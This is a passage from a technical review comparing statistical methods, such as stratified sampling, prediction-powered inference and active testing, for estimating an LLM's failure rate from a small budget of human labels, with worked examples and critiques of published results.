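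They also replaced the confidence matching with random draws inside each cluster. For Qwen2.5, random draws were better in two of eight settings and worse in six. For Phi-4, all eight figures are identical to those the paper gives for a different experiment, which used hidden states from the last layer, so one set is probably a copying error. Each result is the median of only ten runs.

### Strata based on surprise

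Guerriero and colleagues compared eight methods, including one that stratified inputs by likelihood-based surprise, using ten strata and 200 labels. On handwritten digits, this method found 27 failures on average, compared with 15 for random sampling, so surprise helped predict failure. But its accuracy estimates were only about as good as those from random sampling.

The allocation rule may be the reason, because it assigned labels to each stratum according to how much the surprise scores varied, whereas Neyman allocation is based on how much failure varies. The scores in a stratum of very unusual inputs can vary widely even when those inputs fail at a steady rate. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends this work to LLMs for code, also with 200 labels.

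Clotho, which Yoon and colleagues built on their hidden-state findings, measures how surprising a prompt is relative to prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. It needs labels to locate those prompts. With an average of 5.4% of the inputs labelled, it scored a failing prompt higher than a passing one 71.6% of the time. The two-group risk score in the running example would do so about 78% of the time, counting ties as half.

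When Yoon and colleagues used Clotho to rank prompts for commercial models, the top 100 contained 42.5 failures on average, compared with 18.7 in a random order. Clotho doesn't estimate the failure rate, but an evaluator could use its score to form strata. However, labelling 5.4% of a pool of 10,000 prompts would take 540 labels, more than the whole budget of 200.

### A direct test on LLM answers

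Zhu and colleagues ran the most direct test of clustering by meaning. They used GPT-4o mini's answers to the five MMLU-Pro subjects, with budgets of up to 100 labels and 100 runs at each. Their method works as follows:

1. Embed the questions with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and cluster them. The number of clusters is the one with the best *silhouette score*, which is high when items are much closer to their own cluster than to the next nearest.
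2. Draw a plausible accuracy for each cluster at random, as TS-Neyman does with spreads, and choose the cluster where one more label should reduce the uncertainty most.
3. Within that cluster, choose a question by density, favouring representative questions and avoiding outliers.
4. Update the cluster's estimated accuracy and repeat. The final estimate is the average over clusters, weighted by size.

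The method therefore combines clusters with typical items. The table gives the root mean squared error in percentage points, first for active testing and then for random sampling.

| Subject | Questions | True accuracy | 20 labels | 60 labels | 80 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 1,299 | 62.2% | 9.1 / 12.6 | 4.9 / 6.1 | 4.7 / 5.6 |
| Chemistry | 1,132 | 63.3% | 9.8 / 11.5 | 5.3 / 6.1 | 4.8 / 5.8 |
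| Law | 1,101 | 37.2% | 9.7 / 11.4 | 6.2 / 7.1 | 5.5 / 5.8 |
| Engineering | 969 | 38.7% | 9.3 / 9.6 | 5.6 / 5.5 | 4.8 / 4.5 |
| Maths | 1,351 | 73.7% | 9.6 / 9.0 | 5.9 / 4.7 | 5.0 / 4.5 |

Active testing had lower error in physics, chemistry and law, higher error in maths, and about the same error in engineering. Across all 15 comparisons, its error was 6% lower on average, which is equivalent to needing roughly 12% fewer labels for the same error.

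Some of the differences between subjects are due to chance. With 100 runs, each figure is uncertain by about 7%. In maths, the standard formula gives random sampling an error of 5.6 points at 60 labels, so the 4.7 in the table is low by chance. In physics, the formula gives 10.8 points at 20 labels, so the 12.6 is high by chance.

### Where the bias comes from

Zhu and colleagues also found that the active estimates could be biased. In physics, the estimates started near 50% and gradually approached the true value of 62.2%. The bias arises because the method starts each cluster with a *prior* equivalent to having already seen half a correct answer and half a wrong one, which pulls the estimate towards 50%.

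The paper's significance tests imply a bias in maths of about 4.9 percentage points at 20 labels, 2.1 at 60 and 1.6 at 80. If the questions formed six clusters with equal shares of the labels, the prior alone would produce biases of 5.5, 2.2 and 1.7 points. A bias from avoiding outliers wouldn't shrink this quickly, so the prior probably explains most of the bias. Maths also has the accuracy furthest from 50%, which helps explain why active testing lost there. In the other subjects, the prior's pull towards 50% does less harm and makes the estimates steadier, so some of the gain may come from the prior rather than the clusters.

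The same prior would be a bigger problem for a low failure rate. Suppose the true rate is 5% and an evaluator labels 200 prompts across six equal clusters, finding about 10 failures. The method adds three imaginary failures and three imaginary passes, so the estimate would be 13/206, or 6.3%. An evaluator can avoid this by using the prior only to choose clusters and computing the estimate from the real labels.

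### Why root mean squared error hides it

Squaring makes a moderate bias look small next to a large variance. In maths with 60 labels, the mean squared error was about 35, and the bias of 2.1 points contributed only 4.5 of that when squared. Removing the bias entirely would have lowered the root mean squared error from 5.9 to 5.5. But the bias doesn't average out across models, so someone who uses the method on ten models of similar accuracy will get ten estimates that tend to be wrong in the same direction.

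An ordinary significance test has the opposite weakness, because it can reject a very good method for a negligible bias. The less a method's estimates vary, the smaller the bias the test can detect. Zhu and colleagues found that root mean squared error and the significance test gave different answers about which method was better in 22 of 30 comparisons across ten datasets.

They propose a test with a tolerance, FT-Eval. A method passes if its average estimate over N runs is demonstrably within ε of the truth, which requires

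|bias| + t × (standard deviation / √N) < ε

where t is the cut-off from a t-test. They set ε to a margin δ plus the same t × (standard deviation / √N). That term then cancels, and the test only asks whether the measured bias is below δ. In physics, their algorithm chose a δ of 0.78 points. Random sampling passed at a smaller budget than active testing, which the test rejected by a budget of 35 labels.

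This is a reasonable check for bias, but it doesn't limit the variance. Zhu and colleagues present the tolerance as covering both. A method that gave 0% half the time and 10% the other half could pass when the true rate is 5%, even though every estimate would be 5 points off. An evaluator gets only one estimate, so they need to know the bias and the standard error separately.

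## The case for combining a few labels with automatic scores on every prompt

Reweighting and stratifying both use a score to decide which prompts to label. An evaluator can also use scores after labelling, to correct for chance differences between the sample and the pool. If a judge model flags 6.9% of the responses in the pool but 8.5% of those in the labelled sample, the sample probably contains a higher share of failures than the pool, and the evaluator can lower the estimate.

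People who favour this approach argue that automatic scores are more useful for calculating the estimate than for choosing which responses to label. People can still label a simple random sample, so a bad judge doesn't affect which responses they read.

### The difference estimator

Suppose a judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of successes. In the running example, it flags 400 of the 500 failures and 285 of the 9,500 successes, or 6.85% of the pool. Reporting that figure as the failure rate gives a mean squared error of 3.4, compared with 2.4 for 200 random labels. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, most evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's verdicts as correct or adjust them with rules of thumb, such as combining its answers to several prompts.

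The judge's bias also varies between the models it scores, so an evaluator can't measure the bias on one model and assume it's the same for another. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) scored ten leading models on MMLU using Llama 3 70B's answers in place of the correct ones. Llama 3 70B gets 79% of the questions right, but the resulting ranking was very different from the true one.

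The *difference estimator* starts with the judge's figure and corrects it by the judge's average error on the labelled sample:

p̂ = F + (1/n) × the sum of (yᵢ − fᵢ) over the labelled prompts

Here fᵢ is 1 if the judge flags response i and 0 if it doesn't, and F is the share of the whole pool that it flags. Suppose 12 of the 200 labelled responses fail, and the judge flags 10 of them along with 7 responses that pass. It flags 17 responses when only 12 fail, which overstates the failure rate in the labelled sample by 2.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from F = 6.85% gives an estimate of 4.35%.

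With random sampling, the judge's average error on the sample equals, on average, its average error on the pool, which is p − F. The estimate therefore averages F + (p − F) = p, however bad the judge is. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) traces the method to work by Cassel and colleagues in 1976. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) explains that this exact result requires predictions that don't depend on the sample. If an evaluator rewrites the judge's instructions to fit the same 200 labels, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be exactly right on average.

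### How strongly to correct

The difference estimator's variance depends on how much the judge's errors vary, rather than how much the failures vary. In the running example, its standard error is 1.38 percentage points, compared with 1.54 for the random sample alone, which is a small gain given that the judge catches four failures in five. A judge that flagged 5% of responses at random would double the variance relative to the random sample alone.

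The remedy is to apply only part of the correction:

p̂ = ȳ + λ(F − f̄)

Here ȳ is the share of labelled responses that fail, f̄ is the share of them that the judge flags, and λ is a multiplier. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the difference estimator. Since f̄ equals F on average, the estimate is unbiased for any λ chosen in advance. In a large pool, its variance is

(1/n) × [ Var(y) − 2λ Cov(y, f) + λ² Var(f) ]

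This is smallest when λ = Cov(y, f)/Var(f), which leaves

(1 − ρ²) × p(1 − p)/n

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. In the running example, ρ is 0.66 and ρ² is 0.44, so the variance falls by 44%. The standard error is 1.15 points, the same as from 358 random labels.

For a pass/fail judge, the best multiplier is the failure rate among flagged responses minus the failure rate among the rest, which here is 58.4% − 1.1%, or 0.57. Replacing an unflagged response in the sample with a flagged one adds 0.57 failures on average, so the evaluator should subtract 0.57 failures for each extra flagged response. In the sample with 12 failures and 17 flags, the estimate becomes 6% − 0.57 × 1.65%, or about 5.1%.

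The next table varies the judge's false-alarm rate, the share of successes it wrongly flags as failures. The judge still catches 80% of failures. The last three columns give the standard error in percentage points.

| False-alarm rate | Best multiplier | Using the best multiplier | Using 0.5 | Using 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| 3% | 0.57 | 1.15 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| 5% | 0.45 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
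| 10% | 0.28 | 1.38 | 1.47 | 2.21 |

False alarms matter so much because successes outnumber failures 19 to 1. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the full correction is already worse than ignoring the judge.

The evaluator can estimate the best multiplier from the labels, but the result will be rough because a sample of 200 contains only about 14 flagged responses. Estimating the multiplier this way also introduces a small bias into the failure-rate estimate, which shrinks as labels are added. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a cautious fixed value. That seems a good default for 200 labels, since it keeps the failure-rate estimate exactly unbiased and loses little precision in any row of the table.

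### Prediction-powered inference

Machine-learning researchers mostly know this method as *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), from a 2023 paper of that name. The paper identifies its estimate of an average as the difference estimator and extends the idea to other quantities, such as regression coefficients. The version with an adjustable multiplier is called PPI++.

PPI usually estimates the failure rate on future traffic, so the judge's overall figure is also an estimate from a limited number of prompts. Dorner and colleagues show that the best possible reduction in variance is then ρ²/(1 + n/N), where N is the number of extra prompts that only the judge has scored. With 200 labels, the reduction is 43% instead of 44% if there are 10,000 extra prompts, and 29% if there are only 400.

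PPI is closely related to stratification. If the judge gives only pass or fail and the evaluator estimates the multiplier from the labels, the PPI estimate is exactly a weighted average of two failure rates, one for the labelled prompts the judge flagged and one for those it didn't. The weights are each group's share of the pool. This is as precise as stratifying by the judge's verdict with proportional allocation, at least in large samples. Unlike stratified sampling, PPI also works on labels collected before anyone ran a judge.

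*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) combines the two methods by applying the correction separately in each stratum, with its own multiplier. This helps when the judge is more accurate on some prompts than on others. For example, it may reliably check an answer about the capital of France but not advice on how to cook a hamburger. The best allocation is Neyman allocation applied to y − λf, the label minus the multiplier times the judge's score. It gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of that difference.

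They tested this on one model's summaries, checking whether the source document fully supported each one. With ten strata based on the judge's score, 300 human ratings gave about as narrow an interval as 600 ratings without a judge. This may be close to the best case. On the same data, they also describe stratifying as improving the reduction in interval width from 10% to 20%. A 20% narrower interval would make 300 ratings worth about 470.

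For a judge that gives only pass or fail, Fisch and colleagues form one stratum per verdict. All prompts in a stratum then have the same verdict, so the verdicts can't further refine the estimate within it, and the method becomes ordinary stratified sampling.

### Labelling where the judge is likely to be wrong

Once the estimate includes the judge's verdicts, the most useful prompts to label are those where the verdict may be wrong, and these aren't always the prompts where the model is likely to fail. If the judge correctly scores a response as a certain failure, labelling it adds almost nothing.

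Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, build a method on this idea. They label prompt i with probability πᵢ and reweight only the judge's error:

p̂ = (1/N) × [ the sum of fᵢ over the pool + the sum of (yᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ over the labelled prompts ]

The best πᵢ is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error. For pass/fail verdicts, the expected squared error is the chance that the judge is wrong. In the running example, the judge is wrong on 41.6% of the responses it flags and 1.1% of the rest, so flagged responses should be 6.2 times as likely to get a label. About 63 of the 200 labels then go to flagged responses, and the standard error is 0.98 points.

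For yes/no questions, Zrnic and Candès start from a rule proportional to the chance of error, without the square root. If the judge's probabilities are accurate, that rule gains nothing over random labelling with the same correction, for the same reason that drawing in proportion to pᵢ gained nothing earlier. They then mix the rule with uniform sampling to guard against overconfidence, which also removes most of the rule's inefficiency. In the running example, a half-and-half mix would bring the standard error down to 0.99 points.

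Their results support the view that scores help most when used in the estimate. They used a survey taken after the 2020 US election to estimate how many people approved of Joe Biden's messaging, with a model predicting each person's answer from their background. Their method saved over 85% of the labels compared with random sampling alone, and around 25% compared with random sampling plus the correction. So for every 100 labels that random sampling alone would need, the correction saved about 80 and the choice of whom to ask saved about 5 more. When they estimated the link between age and income in census data, the correction saved closer to 50 and the choice of people closer to 30.

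These predictions came from a model trained on half of the available data, which is more than an evaluator with 200 labels would have. When Zrnic and Candès trained the survey model on only 10 answers and left it unchanged, using it to choose whom to ask could do worse than asking people at random. Retraining the model after every 100 new answers fixed this. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) examines the same weakness and proposes a version of the method for cases where the uncertainty scores are unreliable.

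An LLM judge's stated confidence can be used to measure its uncertainty. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2025) asked a model to label texts for politeness, stance and political bias, and to give the probability that each label was right. As human labels came in, they learned how often the model was wrong at each level of confidence, and used the square root of the predicted squared error to choose which texts people should label next. This reduced the number of human labels needed by more than 25% in all three settings.

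The multiplier mattered too when estimating how much hedging affects perceived politeness. Random labelling with a multiplier of 1 made the human labels worth 17% less than they would have been without the model. The paper's own method, which tunes the multiplier, made them worth 30% more.

### Adding the correction to LURE

Prediction-Powered Active Testing, which Ashouritaklimi and colleagues released in July 2026, applies the same idea to LURE, the weighting scheme for prompts drawn one at a time. The estimate is the average over the n labels of

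v_m × [ y_m − λ(f_m − F) ]

where v_m is the LURE weight. With λ at 0 this is ordinary LURE. The method draws prompts in proportion to the square root of the expected square of the bracketed term, so the correction changes both the estimate and the selection.

They compared it with LURE, random sampling and active surrogate estimators, which are described below. The tests used four tables of numerical data and two sets of images, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with 500 labels and 1,000 repeated runs. The new method had the lowest median squared error on almost all of these datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, it did no better than random sampling with a multiplier of 1, but it did better with a multiplier of 0.5. Errors were larger when they kept the estimate but used LURE's selection rule, and also when they kept the new selection rule but dropped the correction.

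None of these tests involved a language model or a failure rate. The image tests estimated log loss, and the main results are medians, which can hide occasional large errors. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues argue that the correction also makes the method less sensitive to a poor surrogate, which they blame for LURE doing worse than random sampling on the image sets. The correction removes part of the variation in the losses, so a badly chosen weight multiplies a smaller number.

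### Where the scores do more good

The running example doesn't support the claim that scores always help more in the estimate than in selection. The table shows four ways of using the same judge. Those that use its verdicts to guide selection follow the square-root rule.

| Use of the judge's verdicts | Standard error | Random labels for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.54 points | 200 |
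| In the estimate only | 1.15 points | 358 |
| In the selection only | 0.99 points | 483 |
| In both (LURE with the best fixed multiplier) | 0.93 points | 550 |

Selection alone reduces the variance more here because failures are rare. If the model failed half the time and the judge had the same error rates, using its verdicts in the estimate would cut the variance by 61%, and using them to select prompts would cut it by 31%. This probably helps explain the survey result, since approval of a politician is much more common than a failure that occurs on 5% of prompts.

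However, the selection figures assume that the evaluator knows how often flagged and unflagged responses fail. If the evaluator believed that 0.01% of unflagged responses failed, when the true rate is 1.1%, selection alone would give a standard error of 1.77 points, which is worse than random sampling. Using the verdicts only in the estimate, with a multiplier of 0.5, gives a standard error of 1.16 points whatever the evaluator believes, so it is safer than using them for selection, even when it reduces the error less.

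### Estimates that trust the model outright

Some methods drop the correction. *Active surrogate estimators*, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2022, use the labels only to train a surrogate model that predicts the chance of failure on every prompt. The estimate is the average of these predictions. Because nothing has to be reweighted, the evaluator can pick the most informative prompts without any randomness. The method favours prompts where the surrogate lacks data and where its prediction most affects the estimate.

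Any remaining error in the surrogate passes directly into the estimate. If the surrogate predicts no failures among the responses that the judge leaves unflagged, the estimate misses 100 failures and is one percentage point too low. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues found that active surrogate estimators sometimes had the lowest error at very small budgets, where a biased estimate with low variance can be more accurate than an unbiased one with high variance. They left the method out of their tests of confidence intervals because it has no valid intervals without further assumptions.

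The largest savings come from a method that uses much more information. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, use the results of earlier models on the same questions. The method works as follows:

1. Collect the pass/fail results of other models on every question, keeping only models that behave like the one under test.
2. Compute each question's average failure rate across those models, and how strongly failures on each pair of questions go together.
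3. Label the question that most reduces the uncertainty in the overall average.
4. Update the predictions for every other question, and report the average prediction.

ProEval reportedly needed 8 to 65 times fewer labels than other methods to get within 1 percentage point of the true failure rate. This was for only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on four benchmarks. ProEval often needed only one or two labels, which provide little information about a model. The estimate is accurate mainly because similar models fail at similar rates, and earlier results had already established those rates.

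Huang, Zeng and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased, but in a different sense from the difference estimator. They assume that the new model's results are a random draw from the same distribution as the earlier models' results, a *Gaussian process*. Errors then average out over many such models, but not necessarily for the particular model that someone wants to release.

The bias could be worst for new kinds of failure. If every earlier model passed a prompt, ProEval's main version computes zero variance for it, so it predicts that the new model will pass whatever the labels show. Labelling that prompt would not reduce the method's calculated uncertainty, so the method has no basis for selecting it. If a new model failed 300 such prompts in a pool of 10,000, its estimated failure rate would be 3 percentage points too low.

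In the experiments, choosing unrelated earlier models raised the error by up to 100 times, so ProEval gives no estimate if it finds fewer than three similar models. On benchmarks with no earlier results, it has to rely on how similar the questions' text is. One version that does this beat random sampling on 6 of 9 benchmarks, but on DICES, a set of chatbot safety ratings, its error was 26 points, compared with 10 for random sampling.

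For multiple-choice questions, results from earlier models are easy to get because the correct answers are known. Someone with 10,000 medical conversations would first have to pay for trusted labels on several earlier models, which could cost far more than 200 labels.

In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) predict a new model's chance of success on each question from the results of about 2,200 older models. They then choose questions at random with unequal probabilities and use the reweighted prediction errors on those questions to correct the average prediction, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the predictions are wrong.

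In tests on another 2,200 models, each label narrowed the interval as much as four to five random labels would. On MMLU-Pro, for instance, 1,500 labels gave as narrow an interval as about 7,500 random ones. On a benchmark with no earlier results, each label was equivalent to at most 1.32 random ones. These figures aren't directly comparable with ProEval's, because they are based on interval width, while ProEval's count the labels needed to get close to the true value. Still, the tests show that an evaluator who requires an unbiased estimate can keep much of the benefit of earlier results.

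### A limit on what a judge can save

Without such a history, the number of labels saved depends on the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method beats PPI with the best multiplier if it uses only randomly chosen labels and a judge's pass/fail verdicts, without modelling individual prompts. Such a method can make each label worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels from random sampling alone.

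They then show that this factor is at most 2 if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model under test succeeds. Such a judge can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half.

If a judge's flags are at all informative but it makes at least as many mistakes as the model, ρ² is at most 0.5. The judge's mistakes are the failures it misses plus its false alarms, and the model's are the failures the judge misses plus those it catches. The judge must therefore raise at least as many false alarms as it catches failures, so its flags are right at most half the time. The best multiplier, which is the gap in failure rates between flagged and unflagged responses, is then at most 0.5. ρ² is this multiplier times the gap between the judge's flag rates on failures and on successes, which can't be more than 1.

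The judge in the running example is just accurate enough that the limit doesn't apply, since it is right on 96.15% of responses and the model succeeds on 95%. Even so, each label is worth only 1.79 random ones. If the judge wrongly flagged 4.2% of successes instead of 3%, it would make as many mistakes as the model, and the limit would apply. The better the model, the harder it is to find a judge that makes fewer mistakes. High agreement alone doesn't make a judge useful, because a judge that passed every response would be right 95% of the time and save no labels.

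Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible savings on real benchmarks. On MMLU, the savings factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge of chatbot answers, the factor came close to 2 in some cases but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its pass/fail verdicts raised the factor, to slightly above 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B.

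The limit doesn't cover methods that choose which prompts to label. In the running example, using the verdicts both to choose prompts and to compute the estimate makes each label as informative as 2.75 random ones. The limit also doesn't apply when judging is much easier than the task itself. For example, writing a sound legal argument is hard, but checking whether a cited case exists takes only a database search.

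## How many labels are saved in direct comparisons

Choosing which prompts to label saves labels only if failures can be predicted well enough beforehand. Most papers test this by comparing one new method with random sampling on a few datasets. Studies that run many methods on the same models, with the same number of labels, give a better idea of what savings to expect.

### Thirteen methods on 17 code models

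In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella compared 13 ways of choosing 200 items to label, running each one 30 times on each of 17 language models that other people had fine-tuned to classify code. Three of the models detect duplicated functions (clones), and their items came from a pool of 415,416. Five detect security vulnerabilities, with a pool of 2,732, and nine detect technical debt (code that works but will be hard to maintain), with a pool of 1,255.

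One of the 13 methods was simple random sampling, and each of the other 12 used one of seven risk scores. Four scores came from the model's output probabilities, such as its confidence in its top answer. The other three came from its hidden states and measured how unusual an input is compared with the training examples.

Random sampling had a root mean squared error of 2.5 percentage points for clones and 3.4 for the other two tasks. Two stratified designs usually had slightly lower errors. *K-center* stratification picks an item as the first centre, then repeatedly adds the item whose risk score is farthest from all existing centres. *D²* stratification picks centres at random, favouring items far from the existing ones. Both designs then group each item with its nearest centre to form the strata, and use the usual stratified estimate.

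The table gives errors in percentage points, as a range over the seven risk scores. The last column gives the failures found among the 200 labels when confidence was the risk score.

| Method | Clones | Technical debt | Vulnerabilities | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 41 / 80 / 77 |
| K-center strata | 1.9–2.3 | 2.1–3.0 | 2.8–3.3 | 42 / 80 / 76 |
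| D² strata | 2.0–2.4 | 2.2–3.2 | 3.1–3.4 | 42 / 80 / 77 |
| Strata, labels allocated by spread of scores | 1.9–5.7 | 2.2–7.4 | 2.9–5.9 | 51 / 92 / 79 |
| Weighted draws with replacement | 2.2–2.7 | 3.0–3.5 | 3.1–3.9 | 44 / 89 / 83 |
| DeepEST | 4.9–5.9 | 4.9–8.8 | 8.4–9.6 | 76 / 102 / 95 |
| Rao–Hartley–Cochran | 8.5–11.3 | 6.1–13.2 | 12.5–16.7 | 83 / 102 / 92 |
| Pivotal sampling | 11.6–18.9 | 22.2–26.0 | 15.9–32.7 | 42 / 71 / 60 |

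Rao–Hartley–Cochran sampling splits the pool at random into 200 groups and draws one item from each, with higher-scoring items more likely to be drawn. Pivotal sampling takes items two at a time and shifts selection probability from one to the other until every item is selected or excluded.

Only 66 of the 252 combinations of method, score and task had a lower error than random sampling, and 40 of those 66 used k-center or D² strata. So an evaluator who picked one of the methods compared without testing it first would probably have done worse than with random sampling.

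Sampling variance is proportional to 1/n, so if a method's squared error is 25% lower than random sampling's, it needs 25% fewer labels to reach the same error. By this calculation, k-center strata would save an average of about 28% of labels for clones, 38% for technical debt and 16% for vulnerabilities across the seven scores.

These savings are probably overestimates. The paper's overview of the methods marks random sampling as drawing with replacement, so it could waste labels by picking the same item twice, which the k-center design could not do. The random samples also happened to give larger errors than expected over the 30 runs. Measured against the exact formula for random sampling without replacement, which gives lower errors, k-center strata saved about 20%, 24% and 9% of labels. For someone with 200 labels, a 20% saving is 40 labels, or about three hours of work at the pace of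 the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*.

Some of the worst results may come from the software rather than the sampling methods. Pivotal sampling should have used the same inclusion probabilities as two other methods in the study, so all three should find the same number of failures on average. But with confidence as the score, pivotal sampling found 60 failures in the vulnerability task, while the other two found about 90. If the actual inclusion probabilities differ from those used in the weights, the estimate is biased, which could explain errors above 20 points.

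The study also doesn't show how well weighted draws can work at their best. The designs that drew single items by risk score mostly drew them in proportion to the score, and none used the square-root rule.

### Why finding failures and estimating their rate conflict

DeepEST and Rao–Hartley–Cochran sampling found the most failures overall, but their errors in estimating the failure rate were roughly two to four times those of random sampling. An evaluator who wants to find failures should label the prompts most likely to fail, but estimating the failure rate also requires enough labels on the many prompts that look safe, because a large share of the failures can come from them.

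The running example shows how the two goals part. The table assumes stratified sampling with a fixed number of labels for each group.

| Labels, high-risk / rest | Failures found on average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 / 180 | 10 | 1.40 points |
| 54 / 146 | 20 | 1.22 points |
| 128 / 72 | 42 | 1.54 points |
| 180 / 20 | 58 | 2.84 points |

Increasing high-risk labels from 20 to 54 finds more failures and improves the estimate. Beyond 54, adding high-risk labels finds more failures but makes the estimate worse. With 180 high-risk labels, only 20 are left for the other 9,000 prompts, so one failure among those 20 labels adds 4.5 percentage points to the estimate.

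DeepEST favours high-risk prompts nearly this strongly. If it followed the risk score 80% of the time, as in its 2021 tests, about 164 labels would go to the high-risk group in the running example. The evaluator would find about 53 failures instead of 10, but the standard error would be 2.1 points, about what 104 random labels would give.

This trade-off would suit a team that mainly wants to find failures to fix, but a team that only needs the failure rate would collect 200 labels and get the precision of about 100.

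### What earlier tests on image models found

The code study repeated and extended *DeepSample*, in which Guerriero and colleagues (2024) compared eight methods on nine image classifiers and two models that steer a car.

On handwritten digits, the classifiers failed 5% to 10% of the time, close to the rate in the running example. With confidence as its risk score, DeepEST found an average of 80 failures among 200 labels, compared with 15 for random sampling. But it gave one of the two least accurate estimates on all three image datasets. This weakens the same researchers' 2021 claim that DeepEST finds many more failures while giving estimates of similar precision.

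The other poor estimator was *two-stage unequal probability sampling*, which favours strata with high total risk and then draws an item at random from the chosen stratum. Its estimates jumped whenever a confident classification turned out to be wrong. When it used confidence, its error on two of the three digit classifiers was larger with 800 labels than with 50.

Guerriero and colleagues concluded that the other six methods, including random sampling, were about equally accurate. When they grouped the results in 24 ways, for instance by task or by number of labels, random sampling was among the three most accurate methods in 12 of them.

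*Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) applied the same family of methods to DistilBERT, a small language model, on three sentiment datasets. According to the later code study, random sampling was again among the most accurate methods. The code study's own results are more favourable to choosing items, mainly because it added the k-center and D² designs, which neither earlier study had tried.

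### How much comes from sampling and how much from estimation

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues changed one step at a time to measure how much a risk score helps with choosing responses and, separately, with correcting the estimate.

The comparisons used four sources of data. Three were collections of human preferences between pairs of responses: AlpacaFarm (648 pairs), Chatbot Arena (2,870) and HelpSteer3 (2,017). Two judge models, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3.8, predicted which response people would prefer, and each judge received every pair in both orders. The fourth source was the 19 question-answering systems from the discussion of stratification, with AutoAIS as the automatic score.

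The table shows how much each step changed the mean squared error. The first row compares proportional allocation across ten score strata with sampling that ignores the scores, and uses labels for 5% of each pool. The other rows start from those ten strata and use labels for 25% of each pool.

| Step | 19 question-answering systems | Eight preference tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ten score strata | 32% to 66% lower | 6% to 36% lower |
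| Best possible linear correction | 1.5% to 5.3% lower | 1.0% to 3.5% lower |
| Labels allocated by the scores | 49.5% lower to 71.7% higher | 7.1% lower to 3.9% higher |
| Ideal allocation | 7.8% to 69.3% lower | 1.0% to 11.1% lower |

Stratification produced most of the dependable gain. For the median question-answering system, 50 stratified labels gave as accurate an estimate as about 110 random ones. This gain disappeared when Liu, Zou and colleagues shuffled the scores among the responses, so it came from the information in the scores.

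Correcting the estimate after that added little. Even the best possible multipliers, calculated from all the human labels, lowered the squared error by at most 5.3%. A real evaluator would have to estimate the multipliers from the sample. With a method designed to keep those estimates stable, the effect on squared error ranged from a 2.5% reduction to a 0.5% increase.

Correction also helps on its own. In the preference tests, a simple linear correction without score strata lowered the squared error by 5.5% to 38%, and ten strata without a correction lowered it by 7% to 38% at the same budgets. The two methods use nearly the same information, so whichever is applied first produces most of the reduction. An evaluator who already has a random sample can get much of the gain by correcting the estimate, while one who hasn't started labelling can get it from strata without fitting anything.

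Allocation had more room for improvement but was riskier. On HelpSteer3 with Qwen as the judge, allocating by the scores gave a 7.1% reduction, out of a possible 11.1%. With labels for only 5% of the pool, the reduction was 2.6%.

Learning the allocation from a pilot sample gave mixed results. Liu, Zou and colleagues did best when they averaged the allocation learned from the pilot with the one based on the scores. The averaged allocation beat allocating by the scores alone for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems, and the median reduction in squared error over all 19 was 7%. But it helped in only one of the eight preference tests.

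### Strata as the baseline

Liu, Zou and colleagues also tested active statistical inference, which preferentially selects responses for labelling where the judge may be wrong, and a robust version designed for unreliable uncertainty scores. For 18 of the 19 question-answering systems, the robust version beat a control that used the same pilot labels and correction but chose the remaining responses uniformly.

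The robust version did better than sampling from ten proportional strata for only four systems, and the original version did better for seven. In the preference tests, the robust version never beat the strata. It also controls only the expected number of labels, and it exceeded the budget of 250 labels in about 48% of runs on the question-answering systems.

Using LURE to choose responses inside the strata was little better than drawing them at random from the same strata. With proportional allocation, LURE's squared error ranged from 5% lower to 1% higher for the question-answering systems, and from 1% lower to 2% higher in the preference tests.

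They therefore advise evaluators to start with five to ten score strata, or fewer if the budget is small, using proportional allocation and no correction. They recommend trying a correction or an uneven allocation only when labels from a similar past evaluation show that it helps.

This seems like good advice for estimating one model's failure rate, but choosing between models depends on the errors in the differences between estimates. Although allocating by the scores lowered the squared error for most of the question-answering systems, with 100 labels per system the wrong system came out as best in 14.2% of runs, compared with 10.1% for proportional allocation.

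### Converting a lower error into labels saved

Let r be a method's mean squared error divided by that of random sampling with the same number of labels, n. The method then needs about r × n labels to match the error of random sampling with n labels, so it saves about a fraction 1 − r of them. If a paper reports root mean squared errors, r is the square of their ratio.

| Reported reduction | Labels saved | Extra random labels needed to match the method |
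|---|---|---|
| Squared error or variance 25% lower | 25% | 33% |
| Squared error or variance 50% lower | 50% | 100% |
| Root mean squared error 25% lower | 44% | 78% |
| Root mean squared error 50% lower | 75% | 300% |

Measured this way, the median saving is 32% in Berrada and colleagues' tests (for log loss), and the average saving is 22.9% for Liu and colleagues' strata and about 12% for Zhu and colleagues' clusters.

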